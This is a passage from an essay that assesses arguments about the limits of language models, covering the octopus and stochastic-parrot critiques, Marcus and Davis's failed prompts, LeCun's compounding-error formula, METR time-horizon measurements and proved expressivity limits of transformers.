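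The forecast was already false when Bender and Koller presented the paper. In May 2020, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which was trained to predict text like GPT-2 but was 116 times larger. The blogger Gwern got access in June and, as Michael reports, found that it answered the arithmetic prompts correctly. Gwern used the raw model, which had no training beyond text prediction, so it was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. In OpenAI's tests, after seeing some examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80 percent of three-digit additions. Memorization can't explain much of this, because OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17. The claim that no pure language model could add three and five is *refuted*.

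Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also cites experiments in which small transformers learned to add. Arithmetic was an unlucky example for Bender and Koller to choose, because numbers are partly visible in text. Text that mentions three reasons, for example, usually goes on to list three, which gives even a learner that sees only form something to count.

The bear example is harder to judge. Gwern got reasonable-sounding advice out of GPT-3, but only after some work on the prompt. Michael objects that the prompt steered the model towards official wildlife advice that was almost certainly in its training text. The example was supposed to show B inventing a solution to a new problem. A model that needs that much help with the prompt would also be of little use in an emergency.

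Gwern answers such objections by arguing that sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it. A raw model continues text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a plea for help on the web may be a joke or the next line of a story. Michael makes the same point with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Its top guesses for "A robin is not a ____" began with "robin" and "bird". BERT may not have grasped "not", but its task was to predict which words people write, and people have little reason to write true and obvious sentences about what a robin isn't. Such failures are therefore weak evidence about what a model could do with the right prompt.

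Current chatbots give advice about bears without special prompting, but developers have trained them on more than raw text, including demonstrations, people's ratings and, for many models, images. The ratings seem an unlikely source of the missing meaning, because they record which answer people preferred and don't show the model what "bear" refers to. More probably, training on ratings led the models to use what they had already learned from text. As a statement about GPT-2, the bear appendix is *true of the named system only*.

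The broader claim, that a learner with access only to form would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, is *standing*. Almost no evidence could refute it, because a system that passes a hundred tests might fail the next one. Michael calls it narrow for this reason. It doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a model can plan a journey or check a contract.

### How much of the world shows up in text

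Bender and Koller gave another example, a model trained on the code of all the correct Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, but not on the results of running them. They said it could not learn to work out what a program outputs, because the code doesn't contain that information.

In fact some of it does. Programmers write tests alongside their code, and a typical test states what a function should return. Suppose a file defines a function that doubles a number and then contains a test beginning

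assertEquals(double(7),

The next token should be 14, and a model that hasn't seen that line before has to double seven to predict it. Bender and Koller acknowledged the point about tests, but replied that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them. That would be partial grounding, meaning some connection to things outside the text. Michael doubts this, arguing that the tests are easy to spot from their form and that working out their results is part of predicting the next token.

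Michael also imagines that the octopus has learned from messages alone where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out. It doesn't know what any of these words refer to. It then climbs ashore, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like. The octopus can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. It seems to have learned at least part of the meaning of "lavender" from the messages. Bender agreed that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could take a learner a long way. If the toehold can be small, most of what Bender and Koller call meaning may be learnable from text, except for the final connection between words and the things they refer to.

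Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what they were. Many theories fitted the observations, and astronomers chose between them partly by preferring simpler ones. The octopus might likewise narrow down the possibilities by looking for the simplest world that would explain the messages. The comparison is slightly too generous to the octopus, since astronomers knew from daily life what objects and motion were. But Guerzhoy's main conclusion is modest and seems right: if there are barriers to learning about the world from text, nobody understands them well enough to predict which tasks they rule out.

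Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in January 2022 that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer the question correctly using GPT-3.5, a model with no training on images. GPT-3.5 had also learned from human ratings, but ratings don't demonstrate how tables move, so LeCun's claim about what text contains is *refuted*.

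LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone states the fact outright, but people write about waiters who carry drinks on trays and coffee that spills when someone bumps the table. A model can learn how objects move by predicting such passages, just as it can learn the facts about size that Bar-Hillel thought out of reach.

None of this settles the thesis about meaning. If meaning is defined as a relation to something outside language, a learner that has only encountered language lacks part of it, however well it answers. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject that definition in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that much of a word's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. Someone can know what "unicorn" means even though unicorns don't exist, because they know how it relates to horses, horns and legends. On this view, finding out whether an LLM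 grasps meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because knowing that it was trained on text isn't enough to tell.

The thesis is not about behaviour, because the two sides could agree about every answer a model will ever give and still disagree about whether the thesis is true.

### The stochastic parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the objection its best-known name. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They write that the text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, so any coherence a reader finds in it comes from the reader.

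"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about harm, though people often cite it as a forecast that language models will remain incompetent. It covers the energy and money that large models use, and the people whose views are missing from the training text. GPT-2's training data, for instance, came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men. Several of the dangers arise when models perform well. Fluent text makes it easy to fill extremist message boards, and a fluent mistranslation gives readers no sign that it is wrong. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

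Few of the paper's claims about what models lack can be tested by performance. One exception is its claim that high scores on language tests don't reflect understanding, because the scores collapse once researchers remove accidental clues from the questions. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about arguments, close to the score of untrained people, largely by exploiting words such as "not" that happened to appear more often in right answers. When they balanced the clues, BERT did no better than chance. This was a good reason to distrust BERT's score, but it isn't evidence about a later model that passes a balanced test.

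Yet the paper also leaves room to dismiss such a pass, asking what anyone would learn if a large model could manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". If passing counts as cheating because the model has only form, no test result could show understanding, so the parrot argument is not about behaviour. The claim that a model has no representation of the world is partly about its inner workings, and researchers have since found representations of some facts about the world inside models trained only on text.

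The nearest thing to a forecast of failure is a footnote about a different technology, automatic captioning, which it says "likely may never be good enough" to replace captions made by people. The paper gives no argument for this based on how language models work.

Bender has kept to her position as the models have improved. *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. This is consistent, since better answers do not count against her thesis about meaning.

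In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. But he noted that GPT-3 was not set up to take in or express intentions, and wrote, "That's why no one is using GPT-3 to answer their email" or write a legal brief, except as a stunt. His remark was *true of the named system only*. People now use LLMs for both tasks, and judges have fined lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot made up. Developers made these uses possible without adding an explicit representation of intentions, so the lack of one can't have been what held GPT-3 back.

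### Marcus and Davis's failing prompts

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of sentences that GPT-2 completed badly, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. That August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) listed six more prompts, which GPT-3 failed. The table gives shortened versions of some prompts from both lists and adds the answers that a newer version of GPT-3 gave in 2022.

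| Prompt | Original completion | Completion in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another: the total is | Five (GPT-2) | Three |
| I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent | Creole (GPT-2) | Greek |
| My clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" (GPT-3) | At the dry cleaner's |
| The dining table is too wide for the doorway, so you have to | Remove the door and saw it in half (GPT-3) | Remove the table's legs |
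| You add a little grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it | "You are now dead" (GPT-3) | You take a sip to see if the taste is ruined |
| Don't get Jack a top. He has a top. He will | "get a top" (GPT-3) | "like a bottom" |

Marcus and Davis attributed the failures to how GPT-3 learns. They wrote that systems like it "don't learn about the world" but learn how people use words in relation to other words. In the story about the juice, someone with a cold can't smell the drink and swallows it anyway. By their account, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead" because that phrase often follows sentences like those, whereas an intelligent reader would have considered whether grape juice is dangerous.

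Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that GPT-3 could do better with a different prompt, and gave an example. When they presented their story about drinking cranberry juice mixed with grape juice as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". A random guess would have been right half the time. Marcus and Davis objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

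The full record of their tests weakens the explanation. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list all 157 tests and count 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They call these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they designed the prompts to be difficult and dropped those that a game built on GPT-3 answered well. They ran most prompts at two settings, one that always picks the most likely token and one that adds some randomness. With the randomness, GPT-3 said that the dining table would have to be taken apart, which they marked as a success. Without it, GPT-3 gave a sensible ending to a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, another of the six published failures. If GPT-3's mechanism made these answers impossible, it could not have given them at either setting. The tests show that GPT-3 was unreliable, as Marcus and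 Davis said, but not that it was unable to learn about the world.

In the retest shown in the table, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022, *My Bet*) gave the new version nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He judged that it got between five and seven of the first nine right. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the others, with half a mark for an answer in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court but worries about it. He predicted that larger models would fix the remaining mistakes.

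*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raised the suspicion that OpenAI had patched in the answers, after a question that once produced varied nonsense began to get the same sensible reply every time. Alexander checked each prompt against a similar one of his own and found no sign of patching.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, accepted that many of the examples now worked but said the general problems remained. He also reported a good objection from Davis, that Alexander had retested only prompts the old version got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the new version had become worse at others. A model that answered at random and was right half the time would seem to correct about half its mistakes in such a retest. When Davis ran the full set again, he found a much smaller improvement, with some answers worse than before. He also asked the new version when Sally's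 cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. Its answer included a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) because he expected them to find the failures. He had put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. Few people would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world or would never acquire one. Alexander also complained that Marcus never named a kind of reasoning problem that models like GPT would always fail.

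Counting errors on a large set of questions is a better way to tell whether a general problem is shrinking than looking for new failures. In one such set, HellaSwag, the model picks which of four endings best fits a description of an everyday scene. OpenAI reported scores of 79 percent for GPT-3 and 95 percent for GPT-4, which is about what people score. Some of the questions may have been in the training text, and GPT-4 had also learned from images, so this isn't a perfect test of text alone. But it is hard to explain the whole rise that way, and the scores are evidence about a class of problems, which is what Marcus asked for.

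Marcus held that LLMs would remain "inherently weak" at understanding the physical and psychological world unless developers combined them with symbolic systems, which use explicit rules. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, he answered "Probably so". *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* responds to his later claims by pointing to reasoning models. These are still LLMs, with a lot of added reinforcement learning, and they do much better because they can check their work.

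The published failures were *true of the named system only*. The claim that someone can always find a question that an LLM gets wrong is *standing*, but it would be true whether the model failed on one question in a million or on half of them. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it fails at their task, and neither a description of its training nor a list of its worst answers provides that rate.

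## One token at a time: the argument that errors must compound

Yann LeCun's best-known objection to LLMs, unlike his claim about objects on a table, starts from a failure rate. An LLM is autoregressive, which means that it chooses each token on the basis of the ones before it. LeCun supposed that every token has some probability e of being a mistake that takes the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is right only if all of them avoid such a mistake, so

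P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose the error rate per token, e, is 0.001. The model then gets an answer of 1,000 tokens right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, the probability is about 0.005 percent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the half-life of this probability as roughly (ln 2)/e tokens, which is about 700 tokens here and about 70 if e is 0.01.

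Miranda traces the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a May 2023 post whose title calls autoregressive language models "exponentially diverging and doomed". The mechanism premise is that an LLM writes one token at a time and sometimes errs. The bridging premise is that such a system cannot undo its errors. The argument concludes that LLMs should almost never get long answers right.

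### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it depends on three assumptions:

- The error rate is the same for every token.
- Errors are independent of each other.
- The model never recovers from an error.

The error rate varies from token to token. A wrong date or a misplaced "not" can ruin an answer, while the bracket that closes a formula is almost certain to be right. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish "key" tokens, which depend on facts or distant context, from the rest, and cite a measurement in which about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text were key. But concentrating the risk in a few tokens doesn't by itself make the whole text more reliable. In a text of 10,000 tokens, 900 key tokens with an error rate of 1.1 percent are about as likely to produce an error as 10,000 tokens with a rate of 0.1 percent.

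The formula fails only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If an argument depended on 100 key tokens regardless of its length, the chance of success would stop falling at about 33 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues think something like this happens, but they admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads a question may write a whole page of wrong statements, while its other answers contain none. If errors average one per thousand tokens but arrive in bursts of ten, about 90 percent of 1,000-token answers contain no errors, compared with 37 percent if errors occur independently.

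### Models that can recover

The assumption that matters most is that the model never recovers. Suppose instead that a model on a correct path has probability e of leaving it at each token, and that a model off the path has probability r of getting back. Let p be the share of the time that the model spends on a correct path. In the long run, departures and returns must balance:

p × e = (1 − p) × r, so p = r/(r + e)

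With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, p is 0.01/0.011, or about 91 percent. If a model starts on a correct path, the probability that it is on one falls from 100 percent as its answer gets longer, then levels off at about 91 percent. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero.

The 91 percent is the chance that the model is on a correct path when it stops. The chance that it never made a mistake is still (1 − e)ⁿ. For a reasoning model, the first number is usually what matters, because the user needs a correct final answer and doesn't mind mistakes in the working. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Any wrong token makes the output fail if it has to match a target text exactly, but if only the meaning counts, an error makes it fail only once the model has reached a meaning from which it cannot get back to the right one.

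To recover from an error, the model must detect it. The model that answered "sugar cube" to the riddle about coffee and then justified its answer line by line had an r close to zero. A chain of thought gives a model room to reconsider, and an outside check, such as running a program or using a proof checker, can find errors that the model would miss.

Backtracking can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. Without checks, it completes the task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5 percent. Now let a perfect checker reject wrong steps and give the model up to three attempts at each. A step fails only if all three attempts do, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the model completes the task with probability 0.999⁵⁰, about 95 percent. The probability of success still falls exponentially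 with the number of steps, but allowing a fourth attempt is enough to keep it at about 95 percent for a task of 500 steps.

Real checkers are not perfect, and a model that lacks a fact will often make the same mistake every time. But experiments show the effect is real. Arbuzov and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24. It solved 4 percent of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning in one go, and 74 percent when it could explore several partial solutions and abandon bad ones. Taking the most common answer from several attempts works only when the wrong answers differ, but in another experiment it raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

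### How long a task a model can finish

LeCun's argument predicts that success falls quickly as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured this since 2025. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, which gives LeCun's argument some support.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a suite of 228 software tasks, most of which about four people attempted. METR averages their successful times to get the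 length t, runs each model on the tasks several times, and fits a curve for the model's probability of success, P:

log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

P is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
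| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The first three models are from OpenAI and the last two are from Anthropic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It then grew faster, doubling every 3.7 months over the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

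The estimates have become less precise as horizons have grown. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and notes that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The best models of late 2026 therefore have no trustworthy figure in hours.

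The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

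METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

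The gap is larger still in figures from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) starts from an estimate, extrapolated from other benchmarks, that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the 80 percent horizon on research tasks at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The high threshold may explain part of the gap, because no model can reach 80 percent at any task length if a fifth of the tasks people set are impossible or badly described.

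### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results looked much like LeCun's curve. They roughly fitted a constant hazard, meaning that each additional minute of a task carries the same risk of failure. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks.

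Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts Hamilton's finding that the risk falls as a task continues. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter k to the constant-hazard curve. For a model with horizon h, it gives

P(success at length t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and declines if k is less than 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while the people who attempted the tasks had a k of about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply when the horizon is one hour.

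| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents therefore do better on long tasks than LeCun's curve suggests, and worse on short ones. People's success rate falls even more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. Nobody knows which curve is right for very high reliability. Ord notes that METR's formula fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the task length at which a model succeeds 99 percent of the time is twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's formula.

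OpenAI's agents also appear to succeed on long tasks far more often than a constant hazard would predict. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. With an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes, meaning 80 percent success on tasks of that length, a constant hazard would predict about 3.5 percent success at three hours. The comparison is rough because the 46 percent figure and the 12-minute horizon may not cover the same models and tasks.

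The hazard could fall because an agent that survives the early stages has understood the task and seldom fails later, or because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips at each step, it should have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Many of its failures must therefore have come from being unable to do a particular task, rather than from the compounding errors LeCun described.

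### Why a decay curve sets no limit

Even if Ord's original curve had been exactly right, it would not have shown that LLMs can't do long tasks. Consider a four-hour task and three successive models, each with a constant hazard:

- With a horizon of 1 hour, the model succeeds 6 percent of the time.
- With a horizon of 4 hours, it succeeds 50 percent of the time.
- With a horizon of 16 hours, it succeeds 84 percent of the time.

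Each model's success rate still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, but the task that the first model failed is fairly easy for the last. In LeCun's formula, halving e roughly doubles the length of answer that a model can get right half the time. The formula would set a maximum length only if e stopped falling, and nothing in the formula suggests that it will. In Hamilton's analysis, newer models had a lower hazard throughout, while k changed little.

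LeCun's formula is *standing* as a statement about a system that makes independent errors at a constant rate and never recovers. His conclusion that autoregressive LLMs are doomed to get long answers wrong is *refuted*. Models wrote the Olympiad solutions of 2025 and the proofs of 2026 one token at a time, and a single uncorrected mistake could have ruined any of these long arguments. LeCun blamed autoregressive generation, which reasoning models still use, so his argument applies to them even though he could reply that their reinforcement learning and long working make them different from the plain text predictors he had in mind.

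### What LeCun predicts now

LeCun has since left Meta, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of actions. According to a Chinese account of a speech he gave in Seoul in October 2026, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said the next breakthrough in AI would come from world models, not LLMs. He granted that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, which he said involve predictable sequences, but argued that most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

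This argument differs from the one about compounding errors and is hard to reconcile with it. Programs and proofs are often long, and one wrong line can make them worthless, so compounding errors should have done the most damage there.

LeCun said at Davos in January 2025 that within five years nobody sensible would use LLMs of the current type as the central component of an AI system. This is his most easily checked forecast, and it has until January 2030 to come true. At the end of 2026 LLMs are still at the centre of the leading systems, so the forecast is *standing*, but it will come true only if there is a large change in the next three years. Checking it fairly will require deciding whether an LLM that also learns from video and robot data is still "of the current type".

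His forecast about the next breakthrough has no date, and people could argue indefinitely about what counts as one. The examples he gave in Seoul make a better test. He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without any training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. When someone builds one, its design will show whether it relies mainly on an LLM or a world model.

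LeCun also warned in June 2026 of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). A crash would be easy to recognise, but it would be poor evidence about what LLMs can do, since a company can go bankrupt selling a capable product too cheaply.

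## Proved limits of transformers and what they rule out

LeCun assumed, without proof, that a model can't recover from its errors. Other researchers have proved limits on what transformers can do. They define a class of networks exactly and show that no network in the class can do a certain task, whatever its weights. More training can't help, because training only chooses the weights. The perceptron theorems of 1969 had this form. Arguments of this form are the strongest kind of deflationary argument, because their bridging premise is a theorem. If one gives a wrong forecast about a real system, its mechanism premise must be wrong, meaning that the system isn't in the class the theorem covers.

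### Parity and attention

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s and even otherwise. The string 10110 has three 1s, so its parity is odd. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a network that doesn't use every bit will sometimes be wrong. Parity also matters in logic, because repeated "not"s cancel out only if there is an even number of them.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) examines whether a transformer can compute parity for strings of any length. Its clearest result concerns hard attention, in which each attention unit takes information only from the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that setting a small share of the bits to certain values draws all this attention to them, so the output depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the string is. Flipping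 one of the ignored bits changes the correct answer but not the network's, so the network must fail on some long strings.

Real LLMs use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions, and Hahn proved less about them. Each item in an average of n items has an influence of roughly 1/n, so flipping one bit matters less as the string grows. The network's confidence in its answer therefore falls towards that of a guess, but it could still assign the right answer a slightly higher probability than the wrong one every time. Hahn explained that proving equally strong limits for soft attention would settle a major open problem in the theory of computation.

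Chiang and Cholak then built a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at any length (*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, 2022). Its first layer averages the bits to find the share of 1s and uses this to mark the position whose number equals the count of 1s (position 3 for 10110). The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even. The network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Its confidence shrank with length, as Hahn had predicted, but Chiang and Cholak showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales vectors, can restore it.

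However, when they trained transformers on examples of parity, the networks didn't learn it. The right weights can exist without training finding them.

Hahn's theorem about hard attention still stands, but the broader claim that no transformer can compute parity has been refuted. Hahn had warned against reading too much into the results, noting that for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that handles every shorter string perfectly.

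### What fits into one pass

A more general limit comes from comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth, meaning the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

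Parity is in TC⁰, because the two-layer solution to XOR extends to longer strings. For five bits, the first layer has five gates, which test whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five. The next layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. For 10110, this gives

1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the parity is odd.

A string of 1,000 bits needs 1,000 gates in the first layer, but two layers are still enough.

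Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a TC⁰ circuit can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once. This parallelism makes training on enormous amounts of text practical, but it limits how many operations a transformer can do in sequence.

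Some problems seem to need more consecutive operations as they get longer. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone lists a series of shuffles that each rearrange all five. Researchers widely believe that TC⁰ circuits cannot find the ball for lists of every length. They believe the same about solving systems of linear equations, but nobody has proved either claim. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still lists as open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. So the bridging premise here is a theorem plus a widely accepted conjecture.

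The theorem also applies only to inputs above a certain length, which could be very long. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, halving the list each time. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty rounds would reduce a million shuffles to one. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer network could combine them all in one pass, and the largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers. A network might never learn this method in training, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

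Merrill and Sabharwal also wrote that a transformer that can use its own previous output "would violate our formal setup". LLMs do this whenever they write more than one token.

### What written steps add

Parity shows why this matters. A model can read 10110 from left to right and write down the parity so far after each bit:

| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

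Each entry depends only on the entry before it and the next bit. The parity switches if the bit is 1 and stays the same if it is 0. A string of 1,000 bits needs 1,000 of these easy steps but no extra layers. A model can follow the ball the same way, by writing down which cup the ball is under after each shuffle.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can simulate any circuit with T gates by computing one gate per step. As in any chain of thought, it can read each result back and use all its layers again for the next step. The steps have to contain something useful, though. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots instead of its working did no better than when it answered immediately.

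They also trained small transformers on a problem equivalent to the five cups. Networks that wrote out intermediate steps solved it, while those that didn't were right about 20 percent of the time in most cases, the same as guessing among five cups. The extra information that the steps provided in training was not enough on its own. Networks that had to predict the same intermediate results, but couldn't read them back, still couldn't solve the problem well.

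How much the steps help depends on how many there are. The table shows what Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) for an input of n tokens, under slightly idealised assumptions about attention and normalisation.

| Number of written steps | For n = 1,000 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | 10 | Little, if anything, beyond a single pass |
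| About n | 1,000 | Any task that needs only a fixed number of memory states, such as following the ball |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Checking whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| Any fixed power of n | | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary soft attention and unlimited written steps can carry out any computation. The extra steps don't have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly and can also perform polynomial-time computations.

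The limit on a single pass is therefore *standing*, but the forecast that transformers cannot do long serial computations is *refuted*. Developers kept the transformer and trained models to write out their working, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Merrill and Sabharwal had only speculated that parallelism might be an inherent weakness of building ever larger models.

The results on written steps show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for the number of steps a problem needs may take too much computation. The theorem about a single pass is still a good reason to let a model write out its working on a problem with many dependent steps.

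### Counting operations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that AI agents will fail at complex tasks because an LLM performs a limited amount of computation on each prompt. They estimate that an LLM performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of its vectors. The number doesn't depend on how hard the question is. They found that a small Llama model from Meta performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. They conclude that an LLM, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" on a task that needs more operations than the model performs.

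The paper's bridging premise, that nothing can complete a task in fewer operations than the task requires, is true. Its mechanism premise is wrong because it compares the operations needed for the whole task with those the model performs on the prompt alone. A model also performs operations for every token it writes. The paper's figure works out at about 6.4 billion operations per token, so 10,000 tokens of working would add about 64 trillion.

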